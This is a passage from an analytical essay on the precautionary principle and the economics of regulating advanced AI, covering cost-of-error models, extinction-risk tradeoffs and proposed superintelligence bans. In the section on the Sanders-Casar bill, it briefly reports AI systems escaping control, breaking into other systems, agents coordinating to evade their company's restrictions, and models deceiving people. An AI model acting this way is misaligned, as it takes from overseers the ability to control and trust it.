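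### Gardiner's conditions and AI

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner accepts that an extreme rule is wrong in general but thinks it is right in special cases. The rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The economist John Harsanyi had pointed out that someone who always followed it would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane might crash. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, the first three of which come from the philosopher John Rawls:

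1. The decision-makers have no reliable information about probabilities.
2. They care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.
4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

Human extinction clearly meets the third condition. The fourth is disputed, since Sacks and others regard the fear of catastrophe as a panic. The first is partly met, because experts' estimates of the risk from AI range from almost nothing to near certainty. But uncertainty about the exact probability is not enough to require maximin. If nearly everyone accepted that the chance was at least 1 in 1,000, regulators could weigh that risk against the drawbacks of acting.

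The second condition is the hardest for AI to meet. The technology is already in wide use, and many people hope it will lead to better medicine. Less would be lost by keeping today's models and forgoing only superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But those who want to build superintelligence expect the largest benefits from it. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent one death in ten, each year without it would mean 6 million preventable deaths. Someone who believes this cannot say that little would be lost by waiting, even if the risk of extinction makes waiting the right choice.

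The cautious option must also guarantee an acceptable minimum outcome. If one country gives up superintelligence and another builds it, the first loses the benefits and may still suffer the catastrophe. A verified worldwide ban would come closer to providing this guarantee, although pandemics and wars could still happen.

Gardiner's rule is therefore a poor argument for giving up AI, or even just superintelligence, permanently. It is a better argument for measures that sacrifice few of the benefits. A month of compulsory testing before release delays the benefits by a month, which many people would regard as a small loss even if they expected large benefits from the model.

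Sunstein later proposed a principle that does not require the second condition. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), he argued that regulators should take special care over catastrophic risks, even very unlikely ones, and may pay more than the expected loss to avoid them, as homeowners do when they buy fire insurance. If an engineered virus had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing ten million people, the expected loss would be 10,000 lives. A government might reasonably accept the costs it would normally accept to save 15,000, since so many deaths at once would also overwhelm hospitals and disrupt the economy. But it must also count the precaution's own costs and harms, including any catastrophe it might cause.

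This version is the most useful for AI because it takes unlikely disasters seriously while still counting the benefits. It does not specify how much extra precaution to take, so two regulators who agree on every fact could choose different amounts. The amount depends on how much worse it would be to wrongly permit a model than to wrongly restrict one, and on how well the available tests can tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

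### The principle in proposals for AI

An early attack on applying the principle to AI came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, warned of slower innovation, higher prices and a less competitive economy. It urged governments to follow an "innovation principle" instead, arguing that the overwhelming majority of innovations are beneficial and carry only modest, reversible risks. This was a reasonable description of most AI in 2019, when chatbots still struggled to hold a conversation. Applying the same argument to frontier models assumes that their risks are also modest and reversible, which is the main question about them.

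ITIF criticized the strong version or something stricter, and its alternative is nearly the opposite, since speculative harms would hardly ever justify a restriction. A European industry group had promoted a milder innovation principle since 2013. It holds that EU institutions should assess and address how their proposals affect innovation. If this only means taking the harm from mistaken restrictions into account, it is compatible with the Rio Declaration and the Commission's conditions.

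*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) uses the weak version to argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate the risk of extinction from AI. It holds that precaution is a general principle of international law, and that the human right to life obliges states to protect people as well as refrain from killing them. The paper concludes that states may not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse to wait, because experts generally agree that the risk is above zero and extinction would be irreversible.

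The legal premise is open to challenge. The European Commission called precaution a full principle of international law in 2000, but in 2002 an American official, John Graham, compared a universal precautionary principle to a unicorn. The World Trade Organization's appeal judges declined to rule on the question in the hormone case. A trigger of "above zero" is also too low, because almost any activity has some conceivable path to disaster. The Commission's requirement of reasonable grounds for concern would work better. Even if Druzin and colleagues are right about the duty, it does not specify what a state must do, and a state might claim to have met it with a modest testing programme.

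In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, published a statement on superintelligence that is far more specific about the remedy. The signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. This is the strong version with a very high standard of proof, though it is slightly less demanding than Blackwelder's, because scientists could agree that a project was safe without proving that harm was impossible. Safety evidence alone could not satisfy the additional condition of public support.

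The Sanders-Casar bill of September 2026 is stricter than even the super-strong version in one respect, because its ban on superintelligence is permanent. A developer could not lift the ban by proving that its system was safe. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar released before the bill, defined superintelligence to include systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The definition in the bill itself appears narrower. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it covers systems that beat people in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

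The bill would also ban systems with what its sponsors call precursor characteristics. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, found several leading models deceiving people in experiments in 2024, so a literal reading might cover products already on sale.

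The pause on advanced AI has a different trigger. Stan reports that it would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 had already passed that level in 2023. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Developers could not shorten it by producing evidence of safety, and a president who disliked the rules could prolong it by leaving posts empty. After the pause, companies would submit plans before development and need approval before deployment. This last stage is the usual form of the strong version, similar to drug approval.

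The sponsors base their case partly on reported incidents. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had escaped control and broken into other companies' systems. It also reports that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had coordinated to get around the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took almost two weeks to notice. These incidents are good evidence that developers cannot always control their systems and weaker evidence that a system could destroy humanity, but under any version of the principle a government may act before it has proof of that. Some people in the industry also support the bill, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer quoted in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti,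 2026).

Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman replied for the R Street Institute that the bill would damage economic growth, national security and free speech, and that its pause has no definite end. They cite a projection that companies will invest $10.3 trillion in AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. That figure measures planned spending, not the benefit to society, and some of the money would go to other uses if Congress stopped the projects. But it makes it hard to argue that the country would lose little by pausing, as Gardiner's second condition requires.

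Their objection to the open-ended pause is the stronger one, and the sponsors could meet it by setting an end date or by letting developers prove their case. Under Steel's efficiency test, the sponsors would also have to explain why the pre-deployment approval in their bill would not be enough without a pause. They could answer that a dangerous system might escape during training, before anyone applied for approval. That risk is a reason to inspect training as well as release, but it justifies a pause only if inspectors could not do this in time.

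## How unequal the costs of error must be

Suppose two regulators agree that a new AI model has a 1 percent chance of causing serious harm. They can reach opposite decisions if one thinks that wrongly permitting the model would be 1,000 times as bad as wrongly restricting it, and the other thinks it would be 10 times as bad. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) shows how to calculate what each should do. It treats the weak precautionary principle and a mild innovation principle as opposite extremes of the same decision problem. The regulator should restrict the model without waiting for better evidence if mistaken permission is bad enough by comparison, and allow it without waiting if mistaken restriction is. Between these extremes, the decision depends on the evidence.

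### When to restrict

The model comes from signal detection theory, which engineers first used to decide whether a blip on a radar screen was an aircraft. Suppose a safety test gives each AI model a score. Harmful models tend to score higher than safe ones, but the two groups overlap. The likelihood ratio of a score is the probability that a harmful model would get it divided by the probability that a safe model would. The regulator minimises the expected cost of mistakes by restricting the model when

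likelihood ratio > [P(safe) / P(harmful)] × [extra cost of mistaken restriction / extra cost of mistaken permission]

The costs are "extra" because each is the difference between making a mistake and deciding correctly. The extra cost of mistaken restriction, for instance, is how much worse off society is if it restricts a safe model than if it allows that model.

With a 1 percent chance of harm, the first bracket is 99. If mistaken permission costs 1,000 times as much as mistaken restriction, the threshold is 99/1,000, or about 0.1, and the regulator should restrict the model unless the evidence favours safety by about 10 to 1. If mistaken permission costs only 10 times as much, the threshold is about 9.9, and the regulator should allow the model unless the evidence favours harm by about 10 to 1. A regulator who uses the first cost ratio behaves much like a supporter of the precautionary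 principle, and one who uses the second behaves much like Thierer, although they agree about the chance of harm and follow the same rule.

Without a useful test, the likelihood ratio is always 1, so the regulator should treat every model the same way. It should restrict them all if mistakenly allowing a model is more than 99 times as bad as mistakenly restricting one, and allow them all if it is less than 99 times as bad.

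### What better tests change

Kaivanto measures the quality of a test by its discriminability, which is the gap between the average scores of harmful and safe models divided by the spread of scores within each group. A randomly chosen harmful model scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one about 76 percent of the time if discriminability is 1, and about 98 percent of the time if it is 3.

For the regulator who thinks mistaken permission costs 1,000 times as much, and assuming that scores follow a bell curve, the results are:

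| Discriminability | Safe models restricted | Harmful models restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 23% | 99% |

Compared with a total ban, the weaker test lowers the expected loss from mistakes by only about 1 percent, because the regulator approves only the models that look safest. The better test lowers it by about two thirds. It lets through slightly more of the harmful models, but it also lets through 77 percent of the safe ones instead of 3 percent.

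Better testing also helps a regulator who leans towards permission. If mistaken permission is 10 times as bad as mistaken restriction, this regulator stops only about 4 percent of harmful models with the weaker test. With the better test, the regulator stops 77 percent of them while restricting about 1 percent of safe models. Advocates of either default therefore have a reason to pay for better tests.

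Kaivanto counts a decision as an extreme solution when the chance that a test result would change it is negligible, which in one of the paper's illustrations means less than about 0.3 percent. With a 1 percent chance of harm and the weaker test, mistaken permission would have to be roughly 2,300 times as bad as mistaken restriction to justify restricting models by that standard. With the better test, it would have to be about 25 million times as bad. A rule that ignores the evidence is therefore much easier to defend when the evidence is poor, and the rule should give way as the evidence improves.

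Poor tests also make political disagreements worse. Suppose one group thinks mistakenly allowing a model is 50 times as bad as mistakenly restricting one, and another thinks it is 200 times as bad. If neither trusts the tests, the first group will want to allow every model and the second will want to restrict every model, because the dividing line is a ratio of 99. If both trust a test with a discriminability of 3, the first group would restrict about 4 percent of safe models and the second about 10 percent. Kaivanto warns of such polarisation when people stop trusting scientists, even if each group reasons correctly from its own view of how bad each error is.

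### Whose costs, and of which restriction

Regulators must name a specific restriction to apply Kaivanto's model, as they must for Steel's tests, because a six-month delay and a permanent ban have different costs. They should first find the measures that the cost ratio supports and then choose the one with the greatest net benefit.

The model can also include the risks of precaution that Sunstein described. When governments phased out the chlorofluorocarbons that damage the ozone layer, manufacturers switched to substitutes that were less harmful to ozone but warmed the climate, and some were toxic to laboratory animals. Kaivanto includes such harms in the cost of restricting, which weakens the case for precaution. If restricting American AI models would lead customers to switch to less careful foreign developers, the resulting harm is also a cost of restricting. The calculation should also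 include the value of keeping a choice open until more information arrives, which raises the cost of mistaken permission.

Kaivanto doubts that anyone could do this calculation for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list all its uses, let alone put a value on them. The approach fits specific applications better, and regulatory sandboxes are one way to learn their costs. This is a serious limitation, but a regulator doesn't always need an exact ratio. With the 1 percent risk and the weaker test, any ratio above about 2,300 leads to nearly the same decision. The difficulty is greatest when reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

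The costs must also be finite. If mistaken permission had an infinite cost, the threshold would be zero, and no evidence of safety could justify allowing the model, even if the chance of harm were one in a trillion. If mistaken restriction also had an infinite cost, perhaps because the model might prevent a deadly pandemic, the ratio would be meaningless. Kaivanto traces infinite costs to "protected values", things that people refuse to trade at any price. Some people feel this way about the survival of a species, and many more may feel this way about the survival of humanity. But comparing extinction with other losses requires giving it a finite cost.

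### How much risk to accept for faster growth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones derives such a cost from what people pay to reduce their own risk of death. US agencies value an average life at about $10 million, or roughly $250,000 for each remaining year, which is six times what an average American consumes in a year. In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year it is used. Another year of use raises consumption by 10 percent. The risk costs 1 percent of the value of a year of life, which equals 6 percent of a year's consumption, so using the AI is worthwhile. If the annual risk were 2 percent, the cost would be 12 percent and society should never start using it.

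As people get richer, extra money matters less to them, so a year of life becomes worth more relative to a year's consumption. In this model, they should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, which measures how fast the value of extra money falls. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of another dollar if curvature is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if curvature is 2.

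With a curvature of 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, which would raise consumption 55-fold and carry a total extinction risk of about 1 in 3. With a curvature of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 percent richer and would have run an extinction risk of about 4 percent.

A second version of the model has a single risk at the start, followed by faster growth if humanity survives. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. In the case with a lower death rate, life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years.

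| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

At the higher curvatures, well-being has an upper limit, so even infinite wealth adds little. With a curvature of 2, Jones's assumptions put today's well-being at 6 on a scale where infinite consumption reaches 7. Gaining the last 1 isn't worth risking much of the 6, especially since ordinary growth would deliver part of that gain anyway.

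The case for taking a large risk with AI is much stronger if AI would cure diseases than if it would only make people richer. A second century of life is worth far more than additional luxuries, and avoiding death from disease is the same kind of benefit as avoiding death in a catastrophe. But the 29 percent figure assumes that nobody could halve the death rate without taking the risk. If safer, specialised AI systems could deliver most of the medical benefit, the acceptable risk would fall back towards 5 percent.

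Concern for future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. Jones finds that if society cares more about the distant future and AI does not extend lives, the acceptable risk falls, because more is at stake. With a curvature of 2 and infinite consumption, it falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because a great many future people would also live longer. This increase depends on an extreme assumption about how little society discounts the future, so it is better read as a warning about the model than as advice. Jones also notes that in the model, a 10 percent chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, which many people would reject.

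*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) extends the analysis to several kinds of AI takeover. In one case, AI either kills everyone immediately or raises growth to 30 percent a year. If society discounts future well-being at 3 percent a year, the highest acceptable risk is 45 percent with a curvature of 1, 0.28 percent with a curvature of 1.5, and about 1 in 87,000 with a curvature of 2.

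That last figure is thousands of times lower than Jones's for the same curvature, mainly because the two models value life differently. The numbers in Growiec and Prettner imply that people today consume about 47,000 times what they need to survive, which leaves them almost nothing to gain from further wealth. A year of life would then be worth about 430 years of consumption with a curvature of 1.5, and 47,000 years with a curvature of 2. Hardly anyone behaves as if life were worth that much. Jones's figure of six is at least based on decisions people make about safety, so the 4.9 percent is the better guide, though it still depends on the model's other assumptions.

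The discount rate also matters. With a curvature of 1.5, the same planner would accept the certain extinction of humanity in return for 30 percent growth, as long as extinction came at least 196 years later. Few people would knowingly accept that trade on behalf of their descendants. The planner would because, at a discount rate of 3 percent a year, everything after that date counts for less than a three-hundredth of its value.

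### Spending money instead of stopping

These models offer a choice between accepting a risk and giving up the technology, but society can also pay to make the technology safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. How much society should spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones finds that, even without counting future generations, society should spend at least 1 percent of GDP a year in most of the cases he considers, and the average across simulations is over 8 percent. The exceptions are mostly cases where the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

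In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a developer that does safety research before it advances to more powerful systems. In one scenario, this policy lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent, but customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. The policy is worthwhile if a catastrophe would be worse than losing about one year of those services, which it obviously would be. But most of this result depends on the 75 percent figure, which is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the risk were 1 percent and the policy removed it entirely for the same loss to customers, a catastrophe would have to be worse than losing 65 years of services for the policy to be worthwhile.

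### The cost of delay to people now alive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the medical argument without relying on economic growth. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for someone with a fatal disease. Everyone now alive will die eventually if medicine does not change, so refusing the operation is not safe either.

Suppose people now alive have an average of 40 years left, and superintelligence would keep their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. They would then live about 1,400 more years on average. Launching superintelligence now would raise their life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If it would give them only 60 more years, the limit is 33 percent.

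A 97 percent chance of death is a terrible gamble for most people, even if it slightly raises their life expectancy on average. Bostrom acknowledges that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once, so he adds a version in which each extra year is worth less than the one before. If that value declines at the modest rate he takes from health economics, the acceptable risk of death falls only from 97 percent in the simple comparison to about 93 percent. The result depends much more on the 1,400-year figure, for which there is no evidence beyond the general expectation that a superintelligence would be very good at medicine.

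The more useful part of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculates how long to delay the launch while researchers make the technology safer. If people have an average of 40 years left to live, each year of delay gives them about a 2.5 percent chance of dying before they can benefit. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it raises their chance of surviving the launch by more than that. In the paper's tables, if the risk that the launch kills everyone starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best delay is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best delay is a little over nine years. In both cases, the risk at launch is still about 19 percent. Discounting future years of life at 3 percent lowers this to about 15 percent.

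Many people would find that risk outrageous. It comes out so high mainly because the calculation counts only people who are already alive, and leaves out everyone who would never be born if humanity died out. Bostrom leaves their interests for future work, and cites his own 2003 paper, in which he found that even very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they reduced the risk of extinction. The 2026 paper therefore gives one large cost of mistaken restriction, but it can't settle when to launch.

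Bostrom's practical advice is also less reckless than it seems from the 97 percent figure. Researchers can learn more about a system's safety once it exists, so under many assumptions he favors developing it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it widely. If tests are available, the length of the pause should depend on their results, as in Kaivanto's model. Haggstrom, in *Full Speed Ahead*, still regards the paper as an argument for acceleration, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's plan does assume that a company or government with a finished superintelligence would be willing to wait, even with a competitor close behind.

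Delay would harm some people more than others. An 85-year-old with heart disease has much more to lose from a ten-year wait than a healthy teenager. Jones similarly argues that poor people gain more from growth, so they may reasonably accept more risk than rich people. No single cost ratio can represent all these people, and a government that picks one is deciding whose losses matter most.

### The argument from ruin

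Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer on risk and former options trader, thinks some dangers should not be weighed against benefits. In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Taleb, Rupert Read, Raphael Douady, Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam distinguish ordinary harm from ruin, meaning harm that is irreversible and so widespread that nobody is left to recover from it. They accept cost-benefit analysis for local harms and would apply the precautionary principle only to risks of ruin, where they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the risk.

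Their main argument is that small risks of ruin accumulate when they are repeated. If each new technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending civilisation, introducing one of them looks safe enough. After 1,000 such technologies, the chance that civilisation has ended is 63 percent, and after 5,000 it is over 99 percent. Ruin also wipes out the gains from earlier technologies, so there is no recovering from it as there is from smaller losses.

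This is a good argument against judging each risk as if it were the only one, but it does not show that a society should never take any risk of ruin. The total risk approaches certainty only if the individual risks don't shrink fast enough. If the first technology carries a risk of 1 in 1,000, and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total never exceeds 1 in 500. Weighing costs and benefits also doesn't commit anyone to taking such risks forever. Jones's planner, with a curvature of 2, stops after four and a half years because the gains have made life more valuable.

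A society that refuses every such technology still faces other risks, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. If a technology carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of ruin but removed an existing risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, refusing it would be more dangerous after about a decade. Taleb and colleagues could answer that people understand the old risks better than the new ones, which is often true but does not make the old risks smaller.

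The argument also depends on deciding which technologies could cause ruin. Taleb and colleagues include genetically modified crops because they could spread and interact across the whole world, but exclude nuclear power stations because an accident does mostly local damage. Many people who accept the distinction would classify these examples the other way, or exclude both. AI is just as hard to classify, because a chatbot that gives bad tax advice does local harm, while a system that copies itself across the world's computers could do harm nobody can contain.

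### Fat tails

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar difficulty through standard economics in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), which examines risks with "fat tails", where the probability of a loss falls only slowly as the loss gets larger. Suppose a loss of more than $10 billion is ten times less likely than one of more than $1 billion, a loss of more than $100 billion is ten times less likely again, and so on. Each tenfold range then adds the same amount to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. With a thin tail, such as a bell curve's, extreme losses are so improbable that they add almost nothing.

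Fat tails can come from ignorance as well as from the danger itself. Someone with only a few observations can't rule out that the true range of outcomes is much wider than the observed range. Weitzman combined this with the assumption that well-being falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. He concluded that society should be willing to give up almost everything to remove even a slight risk of catastrophe, a result he called the dismal theorem.

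Weitzman did not recommend doing so. He took the result to mean that the answer depends on how bad the worst outcome is, and that an analyst who leaves out extreme cases for convenience may get a precise but misleading figure. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. One is that losing everything is infinitely bad, but people don't act as if it were, since they accept small risks of death for modest rewards.

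Fat tails are a problem for estimates of AI risk, because nobody has observed an AI catastrophe. But extinction limits the loss, since there is nothing further to lose. If that loss is assigned a finite value, as Jones does, the expected loss is finite too. Weitzman is still right that the estimate depends heavily on the value chosen.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

If extinction is bad enough, even a minute chance of it could justify almost any restriction. Suppose someone estimates that 10 quadrillion people might ever live. A one in a trillion chance of extinction then means an expected loss of 10,000 lives, which a government could use to justify banning even a technology that saves thousands of people a year.

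In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), Bostrom imagined an unarmed mugger who promises Blaise Pascal an enormous reward in exchange for his wallet. Pascal does not believe him, but the mugger can always outweigh Pascal's doubts by promising more. Someone can argue for permission in the same way, by claiming that a new AI model has a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction, so that restricting it would mean an expected loss of 10,000 lives. Because this method can so easily justify either restricting a model or permitting it, it can't help a regulator choose between them.

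One reply is to ignore any probability below some cut-off, such as 1 in a million, but the result then depends on how people divide up the risks. If a thousand products each had a 1 in 2 million chance of causing a catastrophe, every one would fall below the cut-off, although together they would have a chance of about 1 in 2,000. Kaivanto objects that a cut-off based on probability alone makes no sense, because the decision also depends on the costs and on the quality of the tests.

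Assigning extinction a finite price works better. At $10 million a life, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would cost $3.4 quadrillion. Avoiding a one-in-a-billion chance of that is worth $3.4 million, which is enough to pay for a few researchers but not to justify banning a major technology. This argument is weaker against people who count trillions of future lives, since they can set the price almost as high as they like.

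Regulators can also require reasonable grounds for concern, as the European Commission does, and merely asserting a one in a trillion chance of harm would not provide them. Very low estimates of risk deserve the same suspicion because the argument behind an estimate may be wrong, as Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). If a safety study puts the risk at one in a billion, but one study in a thousand contains a serious mistake, the chance of a mistake matters more than the study's figure.

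The objection matters much less if the chance of an AI catastrophe is not tiny. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Such estimates are little more than informed guesses, and researchers who publish on AI are not necessarily good at predicting its effects. But even if the estimates are ten times too high, the risk is still 1 in 200 or 1 in 100, far above the level at which people normally ignore a danger to their lives. A risk of 5 percent is almost exactly Jones's limit for faster growth with a curvature of 2, so at that level the decision could depend on whether AI would also help people live longer.

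## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

A government may do better to delay approving a technology even if the risk looks acceptable today, because it may know more next year. Economists first worked this out for land. Suppose a power company wants to flood a valley for a dam. Nobody can restore the valley afterwards, but if the company waits, it can still build the dam later. Flooding the valley today gives up the chance to act on anything people learn in the meantime. Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that this chance has a value, now known as quasi-option value, even for someone with no particular dislike of risk.

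### A two-period example

Suppose a new technology is worth 10 in each of two periods if it is safe. It has a 10 percent chance of being harmful, in which case it brings no benefit and full use causes a permanent loss of 100. The government can allow full use now, or wait one period and then decide.

- **Full use now** is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8.
- **Waiting, if the government learns the truth by the second period,** is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because it will allow the technology only if it is safe.
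- **Waiting, if the government learns nothing,** is worth 0. Allowing the technology in the second period would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the government would never do it.

Waiting is slightly better than full use now if it reveals whether the technology is harmful, because it gives up an expected benefit of 9 to avoid an expected loss of 10. This advantage holds only if the research would expose a harmful technology more than nine times in ten. If it would expose one only half the time, waiting is worth 4. The harm also has to be close to irreversible. Full use now would be better if it quickly revealed the harm and the government could then withdraw the technology in time to keep the loss below 90.

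The government might instead run a trial at one-tenth of full scale that reveals the truth. If the loss shrinks with the scale of use, the trial brings a benefit of 1 or a loss of 10, an expected result of −0.1. Adding the 9 from the second period makes the trial worth 8.9. But if even a small trial can cause the whole loss, it is worth 0.9 − 10 + 9 = −0.1. The best choice therefore depends on whether society can learn by waiting and whether the harm shrinks with use:

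| | The loss shrinks with the scale of use | A small trial can cause the whole loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Waiting reveals the truth** | Wait (9) | Wait (9) |
| **Only use reveals the truth** | Run the trial (8.9) | Allow full use (8) |

In the bottom right-hand case, a trial carries the whole risk but brings only a tenth of the first-period benefit, so the government should either allow full use or forbid the technology. If the loss were 200, full use would be worth −2, and the government should forbid the technology.

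AI models can cause either kind of harm. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, a trial with a thousand users does roughly a thousandth of the damage of a release to a million. But if a model can help someone make a dangerous virus, one malicious user among the thousand may be enough to cause an outbreak.

### What quasi-option value measures

In the example, quasi-option value is the value of waiting with learning minus its value without learning, 9 − 0 = 9. A government that overlooked the chance to learn would compare 8 from full use with 0 from waiting, and allow full use. A tax of 9 on immediate use would correct the mistake. But waiting is only 1 better than full use, and Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, found that another economist had confused this advantage with quasi-option value.

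A large quasi-option value does not by itself justify waiting. If a safe technology were worth 12 a period instead of 10, the quasi-option value would be 10, but full use now would be worth 11.6 and waiting 10.8. Arrow and Fisher thought irreversibility lowers the benefits of acting, which a government must still weigh against the costs. They did not claim that irreversible actions are always wrong.

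Their result also assumes that information arrives whether or not development goes ahead. Fisher and Hanemann accept that the case for some development is stronger if only development can provide the information. An oil company, for instance, may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California. But botanists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without cutting the forest down. Fisher and Hanemann thought that most environmental questions were like the forest example, and that even where development is needed to get the information, a little may be enough.

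### When better science is a reason for caution now

Supporters of precaution often argue that scientific uncertainty is itself a reason to act early. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, tested this idea with two imaginary economies. In both, people consume something that may be toxic, and the damage depends on their total consumption. The risk is the same, but in one economy scientists will learn more about it before people decide how much to consume later. The question is whether people in that economy should consume less now than people in the other.

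Expecting better information later has two opposite effects on how much people sacrifice today. They can adjust their later consumption to what scientists find, so they can expect to be better off and have less reason to sacrifice now. But their later consumption will also vary more with those findings, and people often save more when their future is less certain. Gollier and colleagues call the second the precautionary effect.

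For small risks, or risks with only two possible outcomes, the precautionary effect is the stronger one only if people's prudence is more than twice their risk aversion. If *v* is the utility of consumption, the condition is

−*v*‴/*v*″ > 2 × (−*v*″/*v*′)

The left-hand side measures prudence, which is how strongly people save against an uncertain future, and the fraction on the right measures risk aversion. In the standard case where utility has constant curvature, as in Jones's models, the condition holds only if curvature is below 1. At a curvature of 1, the prospect of better science makes no difference, and at 2 it is a reason to consume more now. Estimates of curvature range from 0.1 to 100, so the condition is a weak basis for a general rule of caution.

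Irreversibility is a separate reason for caution, because people who cannot remove the toxic substance later may want to keep the ability to respond to bad news. In one example with a curvature of 0.5, better information lowers consumption now from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 if people cannot reduce the accumulated stock. With a curvature of 2, better information and irreversibility have opposite effects, and either can be larger.

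The model fits asbestos or carbon dioxide better than AI, because AI's harms don't necessarily build up with total use. But it shows that "the science is uncertain" is an incomplete argument for restricting AI now. Anyone making that argument should also say what researchers are likely to learn, and what could become irreversible before they learn it.

### Slower adoption when knowledge comes with time

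Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply the argument for waiting to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, in which its harmful uses start to do lasting damage and some sectors cannot switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

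In their numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20 percent, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology are then stuck with it, and each does annual damage worth between one and five times what it produces with the technology. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a disaster is still to come falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without one and about 3 percent after 40. Society should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least harm. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years.

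Full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years, if the new technology improves faster, by 3.8 percent a year. Acemoglu and Lensman's formula implies that after 30 years, about 29 percent of sectors should be using the slower-improving technology but only 14 percent the faster-improving one. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. The other is that faster growth moves more of the total benefit into the distant future, so a delay of a few years loses relatively little of it.

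This result depends on the size of the damage. If a disaster would do less damage than the value of what the technology produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it sooner. The paper therefore doesn't support a general rule that faster progress in AI calls for slower adoption.

The figures of 40 and 60 years also depend on the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, which means society gives up very little by waiting in the early years. If AI already does a job much better than the alternative, the same formula gives an earlier adoption date.

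Acemoglu and Lensman expect companies to adopt AI too fast, because the companies bear only part of the damage it causes. Companies may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. For example, a social media company could profit from AI-generated disinformation even if it was disastrous for democracy. A uniform tax on using AI would slow adoption in every sector but could not correct the order. Regulators could correct it by keeping AI out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is lower, though they would need to know which sectors those are.

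The most important assumption is that society learns at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, since people can recognise many kinds of misuse before a technology is widespread. They acknowledge that early adoption might teach society more, and that this could justify experiments in a few sectors.

### Faster adoption when knowledge comes with use

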